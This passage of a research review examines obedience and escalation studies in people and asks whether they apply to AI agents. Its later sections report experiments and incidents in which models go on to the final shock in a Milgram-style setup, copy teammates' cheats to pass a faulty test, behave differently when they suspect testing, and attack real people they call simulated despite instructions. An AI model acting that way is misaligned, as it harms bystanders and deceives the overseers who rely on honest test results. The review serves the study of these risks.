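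Bazerman's statement gives no sample size or effect size, so it is unclear whether the replication contradicts only an effect as large as the original (d = 0.86) or also rules out much smaller ones. The accounting research is a second reason for doubt. In its second study, auditors judged executives' decisions under the same conditions and did not react to the slippery slope. The claim that observers overlook slowly worsening misconduct may still be true, but the experiment people usually cite for it is no longer good evidence.

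### Retractions and checks on the data

A replication can fail even when the original researchers did everything properly, so the failure alone does not show that the original figures were unsound. Bazerman also reported on Many Co-Authors that, for all four experiments in the 2009 paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data, he never had the raw data, and he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. Nobody can therefore use his records to check the original figures.

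Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* reports that the project's organisers wanted to address concerns about Gino's joint work as a whole. The best-known disputed paper, by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman in 2012, reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. FORRT's *RETRACTED* lists the paper as retracted and records a failed replication by Kristal and colleagues in 2020.

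Gow (2023, *The Gino-Colada Affair*) reproduced an analysis of that paper's first experiment. The published result held with all the data, but when six contested rows were removed, leaving 95 participants, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The finding therefore depended heavily on six people's answers. This alone does not show that anybody altered them, since removing the six most favourable cases would weaken many genuine results too.

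According to the podcast episode *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*, Harvard Business School investigated Gino's work in response to an analysis by academic whistleblowers. The school found that she had "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly committed research misconduct" and suspended her without pay. Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard and the whistleblowers. The finding is about other papers and does not establish that the data in the 2009 article were false.

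Bazerman has also withdrawn his support for a 2010 paper he wrote with Gino and Shu on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. On the paper's Many Co-Authors page, he again reports a direct replication that did not confirm the original. According to the abstract of *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, the main preregistered analysis did not reaffirm the earlier result. This has no bearing on whether slippery slopes exist, but it is another reason to wait for a replication before relying on results from this group of studies.

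A retraction is a formal notice from the journal, so a co-author can disown a paper without it being retracted. Of the dishonesty papers discussed so far, only the 2012 paper on signing is known to have been retracted. A co-author of the 2009 and 2010 papers no longer believes their claims. Neither Gino nor Ariely is an author of Welsh's or Köbis's articles, so the allegations give no particular reason to suspect the data in those articles.

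The University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped notes that Ariely, a co-author of Garrett's paper, has also faced allegations about a different paper. He has denied fabricating data. The allegations are a reason to check who did what in Garrett's study. Ariely helped to design the experiments, but Garrett collected the data, and Garrett and Sharot analysed them, so the allegations are no evidence against this study. The data are available on request, so a researcher with no link to the team could repeat the analysis of the brain scans, including the step that divides the signal by the size of the lie. Testing whether other people's lies grow in the same way would require a new sample.

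## Why people continue, and which explanations could apply to an AI agent

A human finding carries over to AI agents only if the agents share whatever causes it in people. Garrett's participants told bigger lies over time, and at least two explanations fit the data. If they did so because lying stopped upsetting them, a system that never gets upset would have no reason to do the same. But if they did so because nobody had objected to the small lies, the same could happen in any system whose next action depends on how people responded to its earlier ones.

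Most of the argument about causes concerns Milgram, whose results psychologists have explained in many ways. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* mentions, for example, a social norm against openly defying authority, and participants' surprise at the role they ended up in. Four other explanations have shaped the recent debate.

### The agentic state

Milgram thought that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which a person "no longer views himself as responsible for his own actions" and becomes an instrument of somebody else's wishes (quoted in Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*). He also believed that such people lose sight of the consequences of what they do.

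Many obedient participants said right after their sessions that they had been following instructions. But Gibson, Blenkinsopp and colleagues argue in *Just following orders* that participants emphasised obedience as a rhetorical strategy when the interviewer pressed them to account for themselves. If so, these answers are poor evidence of what they were thinking during the session.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with real shocks and no deception about them. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (May 2026), Le and Caspar tested 70 people in pairs in Ghent. One person sat at a screen and heard orders over headphones, while the other sat in another room with electrodes on one hand. The order was to give a painful but tolerable shock in 64 of 96 trials and to withhold it in the other 32. Whatever the order, the person at the screen could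 press a button to give the shock or a button to withhold it, and saw the other's hand twitch on live video. The two swapped roles halfway through. On average, participants followed 76% of the orders.

Participants who felt more responsible for what happened refused more orders to shock, as Milgram's explanation predicts. However, this result was exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.048), and participants rated their responsibility after the task, so refusing orders might have made them feel more responsible.

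Le and Caspar also measured indirectly how much control people feel. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel that they caused the outcome. Participants underestimated it by about 108 milliseconds when they refused to give a shock, about 100 when they obeyed an order *not* to give one, and about 77 when they obeyed an order to give one. The weaker sense of control, which looks like the loss of control Milgram described, appeared only when they hurt someone, so following orders did not by itself cause it.

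The main objection to the agentic state is that Milgram's participants plainly remained aware of the learner. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, call their findings a refutation of the theory. Concern for the learner is strong evidence that people under authority still notice the harm they do, but weaker evidence that they still feel responsible for it, since a participant can hear the learner scream and still blame the experimenter. *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, from the Association for Psychological Science, points out that the theory also fails to explain why, and under what conditions, so many people refused.

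### Engaged followership

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who led *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher developed the theory of engaged followership to explain both obedience and refusal. On their account, participants feel pulled toward both the experimenter and the learner. They continue if they identify more with the experimenter, as a representative of science, and refuse if they identify more with the learner. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney conclude that people who do harm in this way know they are doing it but are convinced that it serves a good cause.

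Their broadest evidence comes from a study in which Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith gave social psychologists and psychology students descriptions of 15 of Milgram's conditions, and asked how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Haslam and colleagues report that obedience was higher in conditions that raters thought would encourage identification with the experimenter, and lower in those they thought would encourage identification with the learner. This one idea puts an impressive number of conditions in roughly the right order. But Milgram never measured identification, so the ratings are guesses about his participants, and the social psychologists probably knew many of the results already.

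Features that should increase identification could also raise obedience for other reasons. Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, tested 160 people and found more obedience when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. They explain this as a conflict between wanting to avoid hurting the learner and wanting to avoid harming the experimenter. Haslam and Reicher could explain the same result by identification. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they cite the drop in obedience when Milgram moved from Yale to a less scientific setting, an office in Bridgeport. This is weak support, because the drop was about as large as the difference between Milgram's two casts of actors in the same condition.

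Another argument is that if people continue because they obey orders, the prod that sounds most like an order should work best. In Burger's replication, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and none after the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on." But participants heard the fourth prod only if they had already resisted three times. To remove this problem, Haslam, Reicher and Birney gave each participant only one kind of prod in *Nothing by mere authority*.

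In one study, 100 volunteers chose an insulting word to describe each of 30 groups of people shown in pictures. The groups became steadily more likeable, from the Ku Klux Klan to a family walking in a park. After each picture, the screen showed a prod to keep going, along with buttons to continue or stop.

| Prod | Average number of pictures reached | Finished all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
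| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 11 of 25 (44%) |

The appeal to the experiment worked best, and people who saw it went significantly further than those who saw the order. The table does not support Haslam and colleagues' general conclusion that people "do not naturally obey orders". More people finished after the order than after the polite request, and the gap between 64% and 44% could easily be due to chance in groups of 25. The experiment also cannot separate commitment to science from simply having a reason to go on, because independent judges rated the four prods on both and the two sets of ratings were perfectly correlated.

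The argument about the fourth prod also assumes that obedience requires a direct order. *Obedience without orders* rejects this assumption and proposes a definition that includes going along with the demands of a system. Under this definition, an employee who does what the job requires is obeying, even if the boss never gives a direct order. Participants' defiance of one blunt command is therefore weak evidence that they weren't obeying the rest of the time.

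Haslam and colleagues also compare incremental wrongdoing to climbing a mountain for a purpose, rather than sliding down a slippery slope. If they are right, an organisation should worry more about the reasons it gives for harmful work than about the size of the steps. But their experiment cannot settle this, because the task became worse in small steps for every participant.

### Later letters and the dispute over the interviews

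Haslam and Reicher count what participants wrote to Milgram afterwards among their most compelling evidence. One replied, "I am happy to have been of service," and urged him to continue his experiments as long as good could come of them. But by then Milgram had praised participants for their contribution to science. The letters are good evidence that a noble purpose can reconcile people to what they have done, but much weaker evidence that this purpose kept them pressing switches.

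Participants spoke differently in the conversations recorded immediately after the sessions. Jarrett reports that only six of the 91 participants Hollander and Turowetz studied used the words "science" or "scientific". Only 11 of the 46 obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment. Hollander and Turowetz took this as evidence against engaged followership, while Birney and colleagues cite it as evidence in favour. The number is consistent with commitment to science being a motive for some participants, but not the usual one.

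Haslam and Reicher (2018) reply in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that the interviewer's questions put participants on the defensive, as if he were accusing them of bad behaviour, and gave them no opportunity to discuss the value of science. This is persuasive, but it also makes the interviews less useful as evidence for any other motive. They also argue that participants talked mostly about trusting the experimenter, and that such trust can itself be a sign of shared identity.

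This second point makes engaged followership harder to test, because if praise for science and trust in the experimenter both count as evidence for it, few answers could count against it. People can also trust someone without sharing his goals. An airline passenger can trust the pilot to land safely without being committed to the airline's success. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) reply in *Multiple compliant processes* that engaged followership is only one of several explanations with empirical support.

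Experiments that vary or measure identification have had mixed results. Birney and colleagues, who include Haslam and Reicher, told participants that the insulting-words task would advance either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience because it seems more like real science. Participants did so in the first two studies but not in the third. They suggest that the third failed because they ran it in late 2020, when social science seemed especially important for controlling COVID-19. That is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

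Le and Caspar found no sign that identifying with the experimenter affected obedience. They split participants at the median score on a questionnaire about this identification, and the two halves refused orders to shock about equally often (d = 0.07). The result was about five times as likely if there was no difference than if there was one, though with so few people a difference of up to half a standard deviation remains possible. Even the low group scored slightly above the middle of the scale, so the comparison included few people who felt really distant from the experimenter. The shocks also stayed at one strength, which the victim had agreed to, so the experiment tests whether people follow harmful orders but not whether they continue as the orders get worse.

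### Trust that no harm was being done

Most of the obedient participants said right after their sessions that the learner was not really being harmed, which is the best evidence that trust kept people going. Turowetz and Hollander call the underlying behaviour "doing being ordinary", or acting as if nothing were seriously wrong.

The main objections to trust as an explanation are that participants may have cited it to excuse what they had done, and that Holland's tipped-off participants were not significantly more obedient than the others. Trust is still at least as well supported as the other explanations, and has the advantage that participants mentioned it themselves.

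### Coercion through silence

David Kaposi has a darker view of the experimenter's calm. In recordings of 140 sessions, he found that the experimenter almost never tried to inspire or threaten participants. When the experimenter tried to argue, participants tended to leave. He mostly said "Please continue", nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined, and it almost always worked.

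In one session, a woman has just given 405 volts, and the learner, who had been screaming, is now silent. She asks, "Think he's alright?" The experimenter says, "Please continue." After a pause she announces 420 volts and presses the switch. Kaposi believes that the experimenter's reply ignored her worry and left her no room for it. In later work, he and Sumeghy also point to the experimenter's silence when participants broke the rules of the memory test. Robbins explains that Kaposi and Sumeghy draw on research into domestic abuse, in which coercive control can include isolating people, regulating the details of their behaviour and making bad conditions seem normal by not reacting to them.

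The woman's question fits the trust explanation just as well. She asked the experimenter, who ought to have known, whether the learner was all right, and his unconcerned reply implied that the learner was fine. "Please continue" also succeeded partly because it came first in the script, so the experimenter used it even on people who needed only a little encouragement. When Haslam and colleagues tested each prod alone, fewer people finished with "Please continue" than with any other. Their participants read the prods on a screen, though, which has less force than a man in the room ignoring a frightened person's question.

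The comparison with domestic abuse also has limits. An abusive partner may control someone's money, friends and home for years, whereas Milgram's participants could leave a stranger's laboratory within the hour, even if many did not feel able to. The experimenter's silence cannot have been enough to produce obedience, since obedience fell sharply when nobody told participants to raise the voltage.

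### Self-justification and fading emotion

The standard explanation of escalation of commitment is self-justification, in which people keep funding a failing choice to avoid admitting they were wrong. The best evidence for this is Staw's original comparison. Apart from the weak replications, the main objection is Schulz-Hardt's evidence that a simple preference for the chosen option can explain the same result.

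The leading explanation for slippery-slope dishonesty is emotional adaptation, in which the bad feeling that holds people back from lying fades. Garrett's brain scans are the best evidence for it, but a change in attitude could have produced the same pattern.

### What an agent would need

One of these causes can operate in an AI agent if the agent has something that plays the same part in producing its next action, whether or not it has human experiences.

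| Explanation | What the agent would need |
|---|---|
| Agentic state | A sense of responsibility that it can pass to someone else |
| Engaged followership | More willingness to do harm for a purpose it treats as important |
| Trust | An assumption that someone else will prevent serious harm |
| Coercion through silence | A record of lapses that nobody corrected |
| Self-justification | A tendency to defend choices it treats as its own |
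| Emotional adaptation | A response that restrains lying and weakens with repetition |

Every AI agent has a record of its earlier actions in the input from which the model produces the next action. If the record contains ten skipped checks and no complaints, it may lead the model to skip the eleventh. Robbins's comparison between Milgram's sessions and a language model's input depends on this. Of all the items in the table, the record is the one most clearly present in AI agents, but the evidence that uncorrected lapses lead to worse ones in people is particularly weak.

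The agentic state applies less naturally to AI agents. Robbins points out that they already resemble Milgram's description of an instrument that carries out someone else's wishes. Developers train them to follow instructions, so an agent can comply without first giving up a sense of responsibility. A model can write that the user is responsible for the outcome, but that sentence may not affect what it does. To find out, researchers would have to vary who is responsible and see whether the agent's actions change.

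Trust is a more plausible explanation. An agent usually can't check whether its user has permission to delete a database, and it may take the instruction as a sign that somebody has already considered the risks. In the 2026 incident in Cincinnati, an agent took a researcher's "continué" as approval to install software that he had earlier decided against. The resemblance to Milgram's "Please continue" is superficial, because his participants knew what the experimenter wanted, whereas the agent misunderstood the researcher. Models that suspect they are being tested are closer to the participants who doubted that the shocks were real, because they too may conclude that nobody will get hurt.

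Researchers can test engaged followership in a model by checking whether it goes further with a harmful task when the instructions give a noble purpose than when they give a trivial one. They don't have to decide whether the model truly believes in science. Even if the model does go further for the noble purpose, they would face the same problem as with the prods, since it might be responding to any plausible reason rather than to a cause it shares.

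Barkett's 2025 test of o4-mini provides some direct evidence on self-justification. It produced the opposite of Staw's result, though only for one model on one task. Researchers can also make a cleaner comparison with AI agents than with people, by giving two copies of a model the same record and telling one that it made the first choice and the other that a colleague did. Both copies start with the same preferences, which removes the problem Schulz-Hardt identified in the human experiments.

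Emotional adaptation is the hardest explanation to apply to an AI agent. It is not known whether language models have states that work like emotions, and even if they do, those states would need a different mechanism to fade. A person's nervous system can change over 60 lies. In ordinary use, a language model's internal settings (its weights) stay fixed during a task, so the same network produces the first lie and the sixtieth, and only its input changes. If an agent's lies grow, the cause must be in the task or in the record of its earlier actions, and removing the earlier lies from that record should remove any effect they had. Further training on the agent's own behaviour could change the weights, but that would be a different process from the one Garrett proposed.

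### Imitation of human behaviour

An agent could show the same pattern as people for a different reason. Language models learn from human writing, which includes stories of people who make one small compromise and then a larger one, as well as many accounts of Milgram's experiments. Haslam and colleagues note that textbooks, television re-enactments and a feature film have spread Milgram's own version of events. A model given a scenario with a teacher, a learner and a row of switches may continue to 450 volts because accounts of the experiment usually end that way.

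A model can learn a false claim as easily as a true one, so an agent could imitate a published finding about people even if the finding is wrong. If psychologists proved that small steps have no effect on people, the textbooks already in the training data would still contain the claim that they do. A failed replication therefore makes it less likely that people and agents share a cause, but hardly changes how likely agents are to imitate the published story.

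It is also hard to predict which behaviour a model would imitate. Accounts of Milgram usually treat the participants who refused as admirable, and the students who read his procedure predicted that almost everybody would refuse. A model that recognises the experiment could just as well refuse, either by copying the admired participants or by behaving as people say they would. So its behaviour in a scene that resembles Milgram's laboratory is a poor guide to its behaviour in a long accounting task, where it may not recognise any story. General patterns of compromise learned from many different texts could carry over more widely.

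### Multiplying the uncertainties

An argument from a human experiment to an AI agent has to get three things right, and the chance that it succeeds is their product:

P(shared cause) = P(the effect is real) × P(this cause produces it, if it is real) × P(agents share this cause, if it is the right one)

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, though they roughly follow the strength of the evidence.

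| Argument | Effect is real | This is the cause | Agents share it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People give shocks to the end because they trust the experimenter | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| People fund their own failing choices to justify themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| People's lies grow because the bad feeling fades | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

The product falls quickly even when each step looks reasonable. Three steps that are each 70% likely give a product of 34%, and three at 50% give 12.5%. Obedience was almost certainly high in Milgram's laboratory, but the argument in the top row still has less than a one-in-five chance of succeeding because the cause of that obedience is disputed.

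It would be unfair to count only one cause, since agents might share a different one. Suppose that exactly one of three causes explains Milgram's result: trust (probability 0.40, with a 0.50 chance that agents share it), engaged followership (0.30 and 0.40) or the agentic state (0.20 and 0.30), with the remaining 0.10 left for causes that agents lack. The total is then:

0.95 × (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.95 × 0.38 ≈ 0.36

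This is nearly double the figure for trust alone. If several causes operate together, as Hollander and Turowetz believe, the figures can no longer simply be added, because an agent might share some of the causes but not others.

Imitation needs a term of its own, because it can occur even when every factor in the product is zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance that agents imitate the human pattern of growing lies. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them operates is:

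1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.21

Almost all of the total, about 21%, comes from imitation. If a perfect replication of Garrett's experiment raised the probability that the effect is real from 50% to 100%, the total would rise only to about 22%. The routes may not be fully independent, since a model could have acquired something like trust from human writing, but imitation contributes so much more than the others that the overlap makes little difference.

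Agents may also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with people, for instance because a model tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in its record. A low product therefore means that the human experiment gives little reason to expect an agent to behave badly, but it isn't evidence that the agent will behave well.

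## How to test AI agents directly

Testing AI agents directly avoids most of this uncertainty. If agents led to a harmful act in small steps commit it more often than agents asked to commit it outright, agents show a gradual-step effect, regardless of what happened in Milgram's laboratory. Researchers have given language models Staw's investment task and a version of Milgram's procedure, and have run thousands of trials on how cheating passes between agents. The results show a good deal about what influences a model, but none of these experiments compares small steps with a single large one.

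### Staw's task with one language model

Barkett and colleagues tested o4-mini on failing divisions and also ran the two conditions with good results, which are needed to test Staw's claim. Each average in the table comes from 500 runs and shows how much of the second $20 million went to the division chosen first.

| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model made the first choice | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
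| The model inherited the first choice | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The interaction is (4.65 − 14.41) − (5.18 − 14.19), or −$0.75 million, whereas Staw's claim requires a positive number. It is much smaller than the effect of the results, which made a difference of $9 million to $10 million.

The two roles differed in more than responsibility. The model responsible for the original choice was warned that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. The model that inherited the choice got no such warning. The warning alone might have made o4-mini more careful with a failing division, so a test that isolates the effect of responsibility would include it in both roles.

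Running o4-mini 500 times provides less variety than testing 500 people. People bring different histories to a task, while the runs use the same network and nearly the same prompt, and differ mainly through chance in how the model generates text. The runs show precisely how this model responds to this wording, but another model or a reworded prompt could give a different result.

In a second experiment, the model advised a vice-president and never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division (0 of 500 runs). After good results, it reportedly supported staying with the successful division in 5.6% of runs and leaving it in 85.8%. Yet when it decided alone, it gave a successful division about 70% of the money. A mistake in coding the answers seems more likely than such a reversal.

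Escalation did appear when two models discussed the decision for three rounds. When the prompt described them as equals who would decide jointly, 249 of 251 pairs (99.2%) escalated, compared with 115 of 249 pairs (46.2%) when one was the vice-president and the other only an adviser. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But every pair was responsible for a failing division, so the experiment included only one of the four groups needed to test Staw's claim.

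The results table for this experiment also contains an error. It lists the average share given to the consumer division as 0.462 for unequal pairs and 0.992 for equal ones, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Two groups of almost equal size with those averages would have an overall average of 0.73, but the table gives 0.487. Somebody probably copied the escalation rates into the wrong column, so readers can't tell how the two kinds of pair divided the money.

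The experiment that put the model in a high-pressure role had no comparison condition. In all 2,000 runs, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over two decades, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues tested this average against an even split, but there is no reason to think that an executive without those pressures would split the money evenly. They needed to give the same business figures to a vice-president with no attachment to either division.

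The prompt also tied the character's stock options to the declining division, so supporting it could have been self-interest. And o4-mini didn't make the earlier commitment itself, but only read about it in the prompt. The experiment shows how the model plays a man with strong personal reasons to protect a division, but it doesn't show that the model defends its own past choices.

Even 2,000 runs can add little information, as the published spread of answers illustrates. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, so at least a quarter of the runs must have given exactly that figure. The upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least another quarter must have given exactly that one.

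Results for one model may not hold for its successors either. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to four families of models. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, the more advanced models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 matched it on one. On questions about beliefs, such as forecasting from past data, the more advanced models gave less human-like and more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. All of these models are now old, but the opposite trends are a reason not to assume that newer models have either fewer human biases or more.

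### Milgram's procedure with eleven models

In a 2026 variation of Milgram's experiment, 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, played the teacher. The learner and the experimenter followed fixed scripts. Each model had 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30 switches. The learner called the first two shocks barely perceptible, begged for the experiment to stop after the ninth and tenth, and fell silent after the eleventh. The model had to begin each answer with a word for pressing or refusing, and could then add a comment. If it refused, the experimenter insisted that it continue, up to five times in a session.

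The researchers varied three features to create eight conditions and ran each model 30 times per condition, for a total of 2,640 trials. Ten of the 11 models pressed the last button at least once, but on average only about 30% of trials ended there. The models differed greatly: Gemma 3n, a small Google model, nearly always went to the end, whereas Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never did.

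Of the three features, the threat to shut the model down if it kept refusing made the least difference. The other two are more relevant to incremental wrongdoing because they changed the model's record of its own behaviour.

In half the conditions, the software deleted the model's comments from the record and kept only the words for pressing and refusing, to test whether a model is more likely to stop if it can see the doubts it expressed earlier. About 36% of trials reached the last button with the comments deleted, compared with 25% with the comments kept. The researchers ran no significance tests, so it is unclear how far this result would extend to other models. Deleting the comments may have removed a useful reminder of the model's doubts, or it may have made the model more likely to continue the pattern by leaving an almost unbroken list of presses. Replacing the comments with neutral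 remarks of the same length would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The other change was that at every odd-numbered button, the software recorded that the model had pressed it, without asking the model. This tested whether an apparent history of obedience makes further obedience more likely. More trials then reached the last button, and the average point of first refusal moved from button 7.5 to button 9.05. The researchers reasoned that skipping those decisions would account for a delay of one button, and attributed the rest of the delay to the inserted history.

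That reasoning underestimates the effect of having fewer chances to refuse. A hypothetical model might have a 10% chance of refusing at each button, regardless of what came before. If it decides at all 12 buttons, and a trial without a refusal counts as 13, as it did in the experiment, its first refusal comes at button 7.5 on average. If it decides only at the six even-numbered buttons, the average is 9.9. That delay of 2.4 buttons is longer than the observed delay of 1.55, even though earlier presses have no effect on this model. Real models are more complicated, but the observed delay is not good evidence that the inserted presses influenced them.

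The software may also have made the models seem more obedient than they were. When an answer did not begin with one of the required words and the software could not identify a decision elsewhere in it, it was discarded and the model was asked again, up to ten times. Many of the discarded answers were probably refusals. Suppose a model refuses half the time, and half of its refusals are in the wrong format. Of every 100 first answers, the software will accept 50 presses and 25 refusals, so the model will seem to obey 67% of the time. Between a third and 62% of the answers from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had an invalid format, which makes their results especially hard to interpret.

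Every trial began at the first button. Because the model was never asked for the strongest shock at once, the experiment, like Milgram's, cannot show whether the small steps mattered. The researchers suggest a follow-up in which the model cannot see its earlier actions. That would test whether seeing those actions influences the model, but the requests would still rise in small steps.

The models may also have recognised the scenario, since the word pairs, the learner and the line "You have no other choice, you must go on" all come from Milgram. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reports an early simulation in which obedience dropped most sharply at 300 volts, the point at which the learner first protested in Milgram's 1963 study. A model could produce that pattern by imitating the published results. The researchers therefore added a new destructive obedience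 scenario that did not resemble Milgram's.

Longer conversations do not by themselves seem to make models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher, with one asking the other for something unsafe. Compliance was 2 to 4 percentage points higher when the requesting character had the higher status, but it did not increase as the conversation went on. For GPT-5 facing a superior, it was 7.6% at the fifth turn and 7.1% at the fifteenth, and two smaller models showed similar slight declines. Because the requests did not become steadily worse, these results are evidence about the effect of more turns, not about the effect of escalating requests. Deliberate attacks that use many turns can weaken a model's refusals,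 but they do not show whether an agent drifts when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The largest of these projects concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem, with instructions not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report a task it could not complete. One test was faulty and no correct program could pass it, so any agent that passed it had almost certainly cheated.

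Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that could read one another's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The 94% and 4% figures come from live teams, in which nobody assigned agents to see a cheat. Some problems may have tempted everybody, so the agents who saw cheating may have been the ones most likely to cheat anyway. A similar problem affects real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in one swarm would probably not have found their peers' exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

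Vaid's later experiments solve this problem by controlling what each agent sees. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. This is strong evidence that agents copy their peers, but not evidence of incremental wrongdoing, because another agent committed the earlier violation.

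A few of the experiments come closer to that question.

| What the agents had in their record | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted cheat, shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 (86%) | The same cheat, shown as a teammate's | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| An earlier problem with an accepted cheat in view, in the same conversation | 70% | An earlier problem with nothing in the team record | 32% |
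| Only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | Only the notes of an agent that had seen an empty record | 32% |

In the first row, an agent's supposed past conduct influenced it slightly less than a teammate's did. If agents were under special pressure to stay consistent with themselves, their own conduct should have influenced them more. But somebody else had written the "earlier attempt", so the agent may not have treated it as its own.

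The second row is the best sign that misconduct carries over from one task to the next, but it mixes two influences, because the conversation contained both the teammate's cheat and whatever the agent did after seeing it. Deleting the teammate's submission while keeping the agent's own would separate them. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, as we would expect if earlier violations affect later behaviour only through the text that remains.

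None of the experiments offered agents progressively worse things to do, because cheating on the second problem was the same offence as cheating on the first. In networks of 256 agents, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. This shows that cheating spread through the population, but each agent could still have switched abruptly from honest work to cheating. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

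The way earlier cheats were labelled is relevant to the idea that uncorrected lapses lead to further ones. When the record added that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34%) cheated themselves. Correction reduced cheating but left a working method visible, and every honest solution still failed the test.

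Most of the evidence concerns a single model, which supplied 16,129 of the agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where its record contained an accepted cheat. Zero cheats in 84 trials is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%, which is still far below the other models' rates. Vaid cautions that the order of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid describes the experiments as preregistered, but committed the plans to the project's own repository, so outsiders can't check the plans' contents or when they were written until that repository is public.

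### Evaluation awareness as the counterpart of disbelief

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that somebody is testing it. It creates the same difficulty as Milgram's participants doubting that the shocks were real, because the researcher doesn't know what situation the model is responding to. The model may behave better than usual because it suspects somebody is judging its conduct, or worse because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody would get hurt.

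In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described them as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a closed simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that these people were real. The more of this information the notes contained, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Yet it continued to attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of information. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

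A model's statement that nobody is real may therefore be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway. Some of the doubts that Milgram's obedient participants expressed may have been excuses too. The researchers also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

The most careful current measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use come from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked which were which. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families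 the newest release scored highest.

These scores measure what a model can detect when a researcher asks, not what it thinks about while working. Holland's persistent questioning of his participants had a similar weakness. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. In one comparison, all the models judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so a researcher who compares one model's test transcripts with another model's real ones may be measuring differences in style.

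Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test unprompted. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than earlier models. But a model can recognize a test without saying so, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 sometimes did. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

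How much this awareness changes behaviour is less clear, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In some experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, with open-weight models, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers.

### A design that isolates the small steps

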